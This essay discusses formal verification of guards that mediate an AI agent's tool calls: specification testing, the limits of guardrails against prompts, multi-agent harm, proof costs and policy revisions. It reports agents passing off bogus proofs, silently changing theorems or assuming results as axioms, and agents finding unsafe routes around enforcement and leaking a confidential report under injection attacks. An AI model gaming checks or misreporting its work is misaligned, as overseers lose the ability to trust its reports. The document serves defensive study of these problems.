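Independent review is the only check that can find a rule nobody has thought of. But reviewers miss things, and manual inspection missed the fault at Notional Finance. Language models are not reliable substitutes. In an experiment in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) with sets of 64 rules, model reviews succeeded in only 2 or 3 of 10 cases at finding a rule that could never apply. Ordinary static checks, which use no model, found every structural fault the researchers had planted. Programs can therefore check the structure of the rules while people concentrate on their meaning.

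*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a more systematic review. A pipeline numbers the requirements in the written policy and links them to formal rules, which exposes any requirement or rule without a counterpart. A separate step then describes each formal rule in ordinary language, without access to the original requirement. For the mistranslated refund deadline, the description should read "within 30 days of the order", and comparing it with the shop's policy would reveal the mistake.

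Goldweber and colleagues developed three techniques for testing specifications themselves. They applied the techniques to 14 Dafny specifications, six of them from real verified systems, and found ten errors in those six systems. The systems' developers confirmed all ten.

The simplest technique is an automatic check of whether a specification restricts every part of the output and whether those restrictions depend on the input. It led the researchers to five of the ten errors. Only one produced the strongest warning, and the other four produced weaker ones that each took less than an hour to investigate.

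Mutation means making a small change to the specification and rerunning the existing proof. For example, AWS's refund policy permits amounts `< 500`, so the proof succeeds for a specification that says the policy never permits more than $500. The proof still succeeds if the specification is changed to say that the policy never permits $500 or more, which shows that the policy is stricter than the original specification required. A person then has to decide whether the shop meant to refuse a refund of exactly $500.

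Goldweber and colleagues automatically discard changes that make the specification weaker or vacuous, because the tester learns nothing new from them. Of the 61 changes that survived in their tests, they judged 13 to be false alarms. Mutation led to the discovery of two of the ten errors. One was in a verified file server, whose specification would have accepted a program that always returned an error. Finding and confirming it took one to two hours, including time to understand the code. Amaral and Mendes mutate the program instead of the specification. Changing the specification may reveal nothing if the program and the specification share the same mistake.

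The researchers also wrote small proofs about chosen cases. For the payment mediator with C = 60 and H = 0, such proofs could show that the specification accepts a payment of 40 and rejects payments of 41 and −50. If one of these proofs fails, the tester tries to prove the opposite, and a successful proof gives a counterexample. In a test with ten faulty sorting specifications, neither cases that should pass nor cases that should fail were enough on their own.

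This technique found the other three errors, all in a protocol for reaching agreement on a blockchain. The protocol's specification stopped attackers from forwarding some signatures they had received, but elsewhere let them use signatures they had never received. The errors partly cancelled out, so the safety proof succeeded until the researchers corrected the restriction on forwarding. An error in the description of the attacker can therefore make a proof succeed when it shouldn't, just as an error in the safety rule can.

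A theorem about wanted actions extends these cases to a whole class. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a compact condition for programs that an agent submits, and it works equally well for refunds. Let O be the requests the mediator must approve, P the requests it may approve, and A the requests it does approve. Then the requirement is

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A missing rule can let A include a request that isn't in P, and a rule that is too strict leaves part of O outside A. For the shop, O could contain every confirmed refund of up to $500 that doesn't exceed the price of the customer's own order. The shop has to write O independently of the guard, or the theorem would be trivial. A solver can then search for a request in O that the policy refuses, or one outside P that the policy permits, but it can only compare the policy with what people have written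 down.

For the same reason, whoever writes a specification should not derive it from the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that models wrote for incorrect programs. Some let the program pass verification, more often because the code had misled the model than because the specification was too weak. In two test settings, the code misled GPT-5.4-mini in 17 and 21 cases, while its specification was too weak in 12 and 13. This supports the information barrier that Moon and Varshney used. But separate authors can still misread an ambiguous policy in the same way.

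### Does some prompt defeat every guardrail?

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, makes a more general objection. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), the peer-reviewed journal IEEE Security & Privacy published his proof that for any finite set of guardrails, there is a prompt that makes an AI system disregard them.

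The proof, which Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives in full, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless words.
2. Choose a number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of up to n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
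3. Suppose a checker could prove the statement for some x. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all proofs, and output the first x for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. This search program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount of code. For large n, it is shorter than n bits but still outputs x, which contradicts the statement.

The checker therefore can't prove the statement for any x once n is large enough. But the statement is about program length, not whether a prompt is harmful, and the policy already blocks the prompts in the proof. The argument doesn't show that any prompt gets through. A filter that refuses every prompt is useless, but it is a finite guardrail that no prompt defeats.

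Vassilev's practical warning is more convincing than the theorem. Language is ambiguous, and attackers can keep rephrasing a request. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief.

Vassilev's list of guardrails includes approval workflows and policy engines, so he intends the result to cover programs like a mediator. Even if he is right that some prompt can make a model propose anything, the proof for the payment mediator covers every proposal, and the wording of a prompt does not affect the sum that the guard checks.

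The warning does apply wherever the system interprets language, for example when it decides whether "fine, I suppose" means consent or whether a message to a customer is harmful. For those parts, it makes sense to follow Vassilev's advice and keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

Pérez-Acle proves a different limit, related to the halting problem. It applies if the agent submits general programs with no fixed limit on running time, the rule concerns their visible behaviour, and every decision needs machine-checkable evidence. A mediator with only `lookup` and `refund` doesn't meet the first condition, but a gatekeeper that checks a coding agent's scripts before they run may meet all three. Ordinary programs rarely cause the problem. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and tests of at least 128 steps caught all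 of them. But for each checker that took a shortcut, Pérez-Acle could construct a program that it misclassified.

### Is one layer enough?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of enforcement can make an agent safe. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 without disturbing anyone's rest. The system can compare the plan with the instructions before the robot observes anything. It can learn that room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure only by observing the building, and it can control the robot's speed only while the robot moves. Each kind of safety depends on information that becomes available at a different time, so Bensalem and colleagues want three separate checks.

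The guarantees are probabilistic. If each of the three checks holds with probability 99%, given that the earlier ones held, all three hold with probability 0.99³, or about 97%. A theorem about a mediator has no such error rate, but the evidence the mediator relies on can. If the system records consent wrongly in 1% of cases, a proof about the mediator doesn't reduce that error rate.

Defenders of mediators can accept much of this argument. A check can't use information that doesn't exist yet, which is why LeanGuard decides each call separately and ties confirmations to the current revision of an order. Defenders also accept that a mediator needs other layers, such as a sandbox to stop the agent from bypassing it.

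They don't have to accept that every agent needs exactly three layers. A refund agent has no speed to control, and its mediator can check the written policy and the order's current state in one decision. Bensalem and colleagues would reply that any single component certifying everything still contains the separate stages. That reply makes the three-layer claim hard to refute, but it leaves little disagreement about what a mediator should do.

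### Harm from permitted actions

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) argues that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Its results concern agents that can run general programs, but the problem also occurs with simple operations. Suppose one agent gives refunds and another gives store credit, and each has a mediator that provably never lets it give back more than the price of an order. A customer with a $750 order could then receive a $750 refund and $750 in credit. Both theorems are true, but the shop has lost $750 more than it intended. A shared mediator could enforce "refunds plus credit never exceed the price", if somebody realizes that both payments should count toward the same limit.

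A single agent can cause similar harm. An agent allowed to correct delivery addresses and resend lost parcels can change an address and then send free goods to a stranger. A history rule could prohibit resending a parcel to a recently changed address, but it would cover only that combination. In a study of transaction-handling agents cited by Dantas and colleagues, enforcement stopped 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in twenty both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main empirical claims.

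Sometimes there is no forbidden combination to write down. An agent might refund angry customers at once and make polite ones wait for weeks. Every refund could follow the policy, and the shop would see the unfairness only by comparing customers. It could set a deadline for all refunds, but it would first have to notice the pattern.

### Rules about meaning

"Be honest with customers" is harder still, because a mediator receives a message as text. The message's type can specify the recipient and the maximum length, but not whether the text is true.

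The shop can make some statements checkable by replacing free text with a narrow operation. For example, `confirm_refund` could send the fixed sentence "We have paid your refund" with the amount from the journal, and the mediator could approve it only after the payment service has confirmed the payment. A proof could then show that the agent never sends this sentence without a recorded confirmation. But customers also ask why a parcel is late or whether a broken part is dangerous, and a list of fixed sentences can't answer every question. A true sentence can also mislead, as when the agent tells a customer whose refund is on hold that "most refunds arrive within two days."

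Pérez-Acle recommends stating requirements in terms of a program's observable actions. For example, the shop could require the agent to look up a refund's status before sending any message about that refund, and a mediator can enforce this with `once`. This makes an honest answer more likely, but the agent can still read "on hold" and write "paid". To catch that in free text, the shop needs a person or another language model to read the message, and neither can provide a proof that the message is accurate.

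## What the proofs cost to build and to maintain

People have to review and test a verified mediator's specification. Somebody also has to prove that the program meets it, and the proof has to stay valid when the program, the policy or the tools change. While the agent runs, the mediator has to check every call. Language models have greatly reduced the work of proving since 2025, but they have helped far less with specifications.

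Run-time checking is the smallest burden. Shivakumar and colleagues timed workflows of three to five tool calls, including the time the tools took to run. The median was 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds with Agenra's Lean core and 0.8 to 1.5 with a Python version of the monitor. Registering a new task took 22 milliseconds in Lean and 0.05 in Python. A language model usually takes seconds to answer, so a customer wouldn't notice the difference. Run-time overhead matters more when the model has to do extra work, such as writing Soteria's plans.

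### Person-years before language models

Three older projects show how much work proofs took when people wrote them by hand: the operating-system kernel seL4, the C compiler CompCert, and IronFleet, a pair of distributed systems from Microsoft. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that seL4 "purportedly took twenty years to prove" and CompCert six, but both figures are person-years. A person-year is the work one person does in a year, so five people working for four years put in 20 person-years. The seL4 team published its proof in 2009, within about five years of starting, and put the effort at roughly 20 person-years. About 9 went into methods and tools that other projects could reuse, and 11 into seL4 itself.

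The seL4 proof has about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. IronFleet took about 3.7 person-years and needed only roughly eight lines of proof per line of code, partly because its developers used Dafny, whose solver finds many proof steps automatically. CompCert has no comparable ratio, because its developers wrote most of the compiler in Rocq, alongside the proofs.

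The ratio also depends on how close to machine code the proof reaches and how complex the program is. *SafeJIT* (2026) verifies a just-in-time compiler, which translates programs into machine code while they run. The proofs cover the machine code on two types of processor and have about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, a ratio of 75 to 1. An earlier version without the later optimizations had a ratio of 45 to 1. The extra proof work is a reason to avoid complex optimizations in a mediator when they save only a fraction of a millisecond.

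At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, a 583-line program, the length of LeanGuard's policies for 43 tools, would take about nine person-months. That estimate is probably too high, because a kernel manages memory and hardware directly, whereas a mediator mostly compares values and keeps a journal.

### Four person-weeks for a reserve

Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, gives a figure for a problem much closer to the payment mediator's. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before executing them, so they use a balance that is three blocks old to check whether a sender can pay the transaction fee. The sender may have spent the money in the meantime. Monad solves this as the payment example does, by reserving up to 10 units of its currency in each account for fees, with some exceptions. The theorem states that if the computers accept a transaction,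 its sender can pay the fee when they execute it.

Proving this in Rocq took four person-weeks in July 2025, all by hand. The firm writes that it "would not be surprised" if AI agents could now do more than 95% of the proof, which would bring the time below one person-week.

The four person-weeks produced a proof about a model, and that proof assumed seven properties of how transactions execute. Category Labs later proved that the C++ function that performs the check during execution matches the model. It has not yet verified the Rust code that decides which transactions to accept.

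Some of the benefit came before anyone had written code. The design document specified a check on only the sender's balance at the end of a transaction, although a transaction can also take money out of someone else's account. That person might then be unable to pay the fee for their next transaction. The team noticed this while building the model and proving the theorem, and extended the check to the other accounts. In June 2026, the team gave the original document to Claude Opus 4.8 for review, and Claude found a different bug but missed this one.

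### AlphaProof Code and the Signal library

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a far larger proof, in which its AlphaProof Code system verified core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and language models first translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote and audited the proofs. They marked 1% of the codebase for people to recheck, and Lean checked the rest.

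Published figures for the size of the Signal proof differ. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives "over three million lines" in its summary. Tom's Hardware reports 1.2 million lines for the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled program behaves as specified. By the latter count, most of the proof connects the protocol to the machine code, a step that proofs about a model of the protocol leave out.

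EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the researchers verified a test program for sessions and messages between two people, not the whole of Signal's library. The verified properties include confidentiality, authentication and the protection of messages sent before and after an attacker temporarily controls a device. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that the proof relies on assumptions about the low-level cryptographic components. It also reports that the result depends on trusting about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description. That is 1/250 of the 6.5 million lines of proof, but three times the length of seL4's C code.

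The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved each faulty version insecure. This is evidence that the specification isn't vacuous, at least for those bugs.

Google DeepMind's verification of part of the Signal protocol took four weeks, while Kohli and Chaudhuri say expert teams have historically needed years. The four weeks are calendar time, so they can't be compared with seL4's 20 person-years without knowing how many people worked on the project. Google did not disclose the project's cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, and earlier verification work at Signal made the analysis faster. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as saying that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications".

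### What people still have to do

Smaller projects report low prices for individual proofs. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved every theorem in a public program-verification benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The benchmark supplied the specifications, though. Somebody has to write them for customers' programs, and the researchers don't yet know how well the result carries over to those programs.

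Agents can also move existing proofs to another proof assistant. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. This is not comparable with the six person-years that CompCert originally took, because the original developers had already found the invariants and the structure of the proof.

Proofs that agents produce cheaply need an audit, because an agent that fails to prove a theorem may still deliver a file that compiles. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes agents that left a placeholder in the proof, changed the theorem without reporting it, or assumed the result as an axiom. The researchers compared every theorem with its original and inspected a random sample of proofs by hand.

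Category Labs reports that agents working with little supervision often need days to complete a proof, and sometimes spend those days trying to prove a property that is false. When asked for a counterexample, the same agents often find one immediately. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a bogus proof sketch for a faulty C++ function, then found the bug when the team asked it to search for a counterexample to the specification. Searching for counterexamples first, and starting the proof only if the search fails, therefore saves time.

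A team without DeepMind's budget can still afford the computation for a small mediator. The runs in *Containment Verification*, for example, used at most 3.4 million tokens each. People still have to decide what the mediator should guarantee, check that the specification expresses it, and find out how the connected services actually behave. Agents can draft specifications and look for faults in them, but a person has to supply the intended rules, such as whether a shop wants store credit to count as a refund.

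### Four kinds of change

A finished proof applies to one version of the program, the policy, the tools and the prover. When one of them changes, the work required and the chance that anyone notices it is required both depend on which one changed.

| Change | Example for the shop | Work | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A faster way to store the journal | Repair the proofs about the changed functions | The proof fails |
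| Policy | Refunds up to $600 instead of $500 | Check the new policy for safety and for lost workflows | Only if somebody reruns the analysis |
| Tool interface | The payment service starts to charge a fee | Correct the model, then the proofs | Often none |
| Prover version | A new release of the solver | Repair the proof, though the code is still correct | The proof fails |

When code changes, good structure keeps the proof repairs local. *SafeJIT* compiles every code generator as a separate function, so after a change to one, Lean mostly has to recheck only that function's proof. In *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, the verification company Cryspen describes proofs that run automatically whenever engineers change the core of Signal's new post-quantum code. If a change breaks an expected invariant, the engineers see an error. According to Cryspen, Signal's own engineers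 can maintain and extend these proofs as part of their normal work.

Changing an invariant usually takes more work than changing an operation. Suppose a mediator has 10 operations and 5 invariants, and every operation must preserve every invariant, which makes 50 proof obligations. Adding an operation creates 5 more obligations, while adding an invariant creates 10 more. Some of the old proofs may also need to change if they have to use the new invariant.

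Agents can do some of this work too. In January 2026, Category Labs considered letting users choose how much money to reserve for fees. The coding agent Codex changed the old Rocq model to allow this and proved the theorem again, almost automatically. It used its own design, which was stricter than the one in the firm's document. When the team asked for a counterexample to the document's design, Codex found a case where a transaction could not pay its fee.

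### When the surroundings change

A change in another component may make the model inaccurate without invalidating any theorem. Category Labs had this problem after it proved its model. While one group of developers was writing the C++ code for the reserve, another changed how the system handles balances during parallel execution.

Monad executes transactions ahead of time and later checks whether the data they read have changed. Under the old rule, any change in a balance forced the system to execute the transaction again. The new rule accepts the earlier result if the transaction only needed a minimum balance and the account still has it. For example, a transfer of 1 unit works the same whether the account has 100 units or 99. However, the reserve check did not properly report which balances it relied on, so the system could keep a result based on an outdated balance.

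On the test network, one computer crashed because a transaction could not pay its fee. The team fixed the bug long before the main network started. The Rocq proof was still correct, because it was about the model rather than the C++ code. According to Category Labs, a proof that the C++ function matches the model would have exposed the mistake. Without such a proof, someone has to notice when a function's meaning changes but its name does not.

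A mediator for refunds depends on outside services in the same way. If the payment service begins to treat amounts as dollars instead of cents, a proposal to refund 4,500 cents results in a payment of $4,500, and the mediator's proof still passes every automatic check. The shop could catch the change by running a test payment before each update and comparing the amount that leaves the account with the amount in the journal.

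### Correct code that no longer proves

Updating the prover can also break the proof of an unchanged program. Provers like Z3 use rules of thumb to choose where to search first. A new version may solve most problems faster but fail on one that the old version solved.

In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), Ochem describes code he had proved correct seven years earlier. It moves data between areas of memory and is written in SPARK, a language for verified software whose tools his company, AdaCore, sells. The code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer prove it. He estimated that repairing the proof would take several days of focused work, and he had put it off for years.

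In 2026, he gave the code and his original article to an AI agent. It repaired the proof in about an hour, with a few hints on strategy. In a second session, the agent simplified the proof so that the prover could use a lower effort setting and a limit of 120 seconds per check instead of 600. Most of the time went into running the prover.

This is a single case from a seller of such tools, and the conditions were favourable. The specification existed, the code already contained much of the reasoning, and the prover identified each check that failed. But repairs after a prover update often happen under similar conditions, so the work of keeping up with new versions has probably fallen more than the work of most other changes. Teams can also keep using the old version for a while, but they miss the new version's bug fixes.

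### How a wider permission blocks legitimate work

Shivakumar and colleagues show that when a shop gives its agent more permissions, things that worked before can stop working if the permissions have quotas. Agenra goes through the permissions in order and counts the call against the first one that covers it and still has quota left. They call this "first-fit" allocation.

Suppose a task may delete file A once and file B once. The policy lists one deletion of B, then one deletion of A. Somebody then widens the permission for B so that it covers either file. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the original permissions with another deletion of A added at the end.

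| Deletions, in order | B; A | A or B; A | B; A; A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Both approved | B refused | Both approved |
| B, then A | Both approved | Both approved | Both approved |
| A, then A again | Second one refused | Both approved | Both approved |

With the widened policy, deleting A uses up the permission for "A or B" because that permission comes first in the list. The remaining permission doesn't cover B, so the legitimate task fails. The agent can also delete A twice by using both permissions, which the task forbids. Checking single calls doesn't reveal the problem because the widened policy still permits one deletion of either file. A test that deletes B before A also succeeds.

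Using up the narrower permission first would solve this case, but no method solves every case. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file A or B, and another allows a single deletion of file A or C. When the agent deletes A, the mediator has to use up one of them before the agent's next request arrives. If it uses the first, the agent can no longer delete B, and if it uses the second, the agent can no longer delete C.

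### A simulation between two policies

To show that a revision preserves every existing workflow, Shivakumar and colleagues compare how much quota is left under the old policy and under the new one. They look for a set of pairs, each with the usage counts of both policies, that meets two conditions:

- The set contains the starting pair, in which nobody has used any permission.
- For every pair in the set and every possible call, if the old policy can still pay for the call, the new one can too, and the pair that results is also in the set.

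If such a set exists, by induction the new policy approves every sequence of calls that the old one approved. Computer scientists call this a simulation. Refinement used a similar argument in the other direction, to show that the detailed program does nothing the simple model forbids.

The widened deletion policy has no such set. The set would have to include the starting pair, and therefore also the pair that results from deleting A. In that second pair, the old policy has used its permission for A but still allows B to be deleted. The new policy doesn't, because deleting A used its "A or B" permission.

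Raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the list, or swapping two neighbouring permissions that never cover the same call always preserves existing workflows. Many revisions consist only of such steps, and Lean can certify them by confirming this, without a search for pairs. For other revisions with finite quotas, a Python program proposes a set of pairs and Lean checks it, so a bad proposal can't produce a false certificate. Checking took about a tenth of a second in the researchers' timing tests.

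### The 51 revisions

The researchers tested the method on 51 revisions, including all 24 orderings of a policy's four permissions and changes to quotas, files, arguments and lookups. A separate program explored every permitted sequence of calls and found that 21 revisions preserved all existing workflows and 30 did not.

Agenra certified all 21 revisions that preserved every workflow. Sixteen used only the simple steps, and the other five needed a simulation. It certified none of the 30 revisions that lost a workflow, and the researchers confirmed each loss by replaying a workflow that the new policy blocked. They wrote the revisions themselves, so these results don't show how often Agenra could certify changes in real applications. A missing certificate doesn't prove that a revision breaks something. In another test with overlapping permissions, Agenra failed to certify a reordering that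 preserved every workflow.

A certificate depends on the trusted Python code. It also assumes that the new policy starts with a fresh task, that calls run one at a time, that the tools and rules for lookups stay the same, and that services and human reviewers respond identically under both policies. If the shop changes its policy and its payment tool together, the certificate therefore doesn't cover the combination.

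One revision came from a real application, the open-source app builder Dyad, whose developers raised its agent's limit from five to ten free messages per time window. Agenra certified the change, but its model doesn't include how Dyad restores a failed message to the user's allowance or resets the count after a while. The certification therefore covers only successful messages within one fresh window.

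### Preserving work is not the same as safety

Adding a second deletion of A preserves every workflow but still permits what the task forbids, so a policy change needs a separate safety check. The researchers show this with an application that may send the public part of a confidential report to one person, once. Raising the sending quota to two receives a certificate because every old workflow still works, but it also allows a second message if a reviewer approves it.

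Agenra can look for such violations by searching all sequences of calls and approvals up to a chosen length. With six tools, the search took 0.8 seconds for sequences of up to six events and 154 seconds for up to eight. It found no forbidden message with the original quota, but found the second message with the higher quota. Search time grows so quickly with sequence length that the method is practical only for small workflows. A clean result also does not rule out violations in longer sequences.

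In tests with live agents, the proofs made no visible difference. The researchers compared Agenra with no protection and with a hand-written guard for the same task. Under a fixed set of attacks, an unprotected Qwen model sent the confidential report in 15 of 20 runs and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. Agenra and the hand-written guard each reduced both counts to zero. The attacks still disrupted the agents. With or without a guard, Qwen completed only 5 of the 20 tasks and Hermes only 10. In GitHub tasks with Claude models, no attack succeeded even without protection.

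The first Agenra policy for the report also had a gap, because it required the text to be public but not to come from the tool that removes confidential fields. When the researchers replayed recorded calls, the verified core enforced this policy and admitted five messages with text from another source. The handwritten guard was unverified but had a better rule, and it admitted none. Adding one rule to the Agenra policy closed the gap.

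### When the proof pays for itself

A proof saves money only if it prevents errors that ordinary tests would have missed. Let S be the cost of the specification and P the cost of the first proof. Let n be the number of changes per year, M the cost of adapting the proof to each one, and L the average yearly loss that the proof prevents. Over T years, the proof pays for itself if

(S + P)/T + nM < L.

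Suppose an engineer's time costs $4,000 a week. A team spends two weeks on the specification of its mediator and four on the proof, for a total of $24,000. The mediator runs for five years and changes once a year, and each change takes another week of work. Spread over five years, the initial work costs $4,800 a year, and the changes bring the yearly cost to $8,800. If the proof removes a 5% yearly risk of losing $200,000, it prevents an average loss of $10,000 a year, slightly more than it costs.

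If the rules instead change every month and each change takes a week, adapting the proof costs $48,000 a year, far more than it saves. Even if agents wrote all the proofs for free and each change needed only half a week of work on the specification, the shop would still spend $24,000 a year. Using the mediator for longer doesn't help, because nM alone is greater than L. The proof would be worth its cost only if more were at stake, for example if the same error could cost $2 million or if many shops shared one mediator, as AWS's customers share Cedar.

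The shop can also keep the rules that change separate from the part it proves. Suppose every refund has to pass both the fixed guard R + A ≤ P and a policy with the current limits. The policy can't approve a refund that the guard refuses, so no version of it can break the invariant that refunds never exceed the price. If the shop changes the limit from $500 to $600, people have to review and test the new rule, as they would without any proof, but the theorem about the guard still applies. The shop would need a new proof if it introduced store credit that counted toward the same total, because that would change the invariant.
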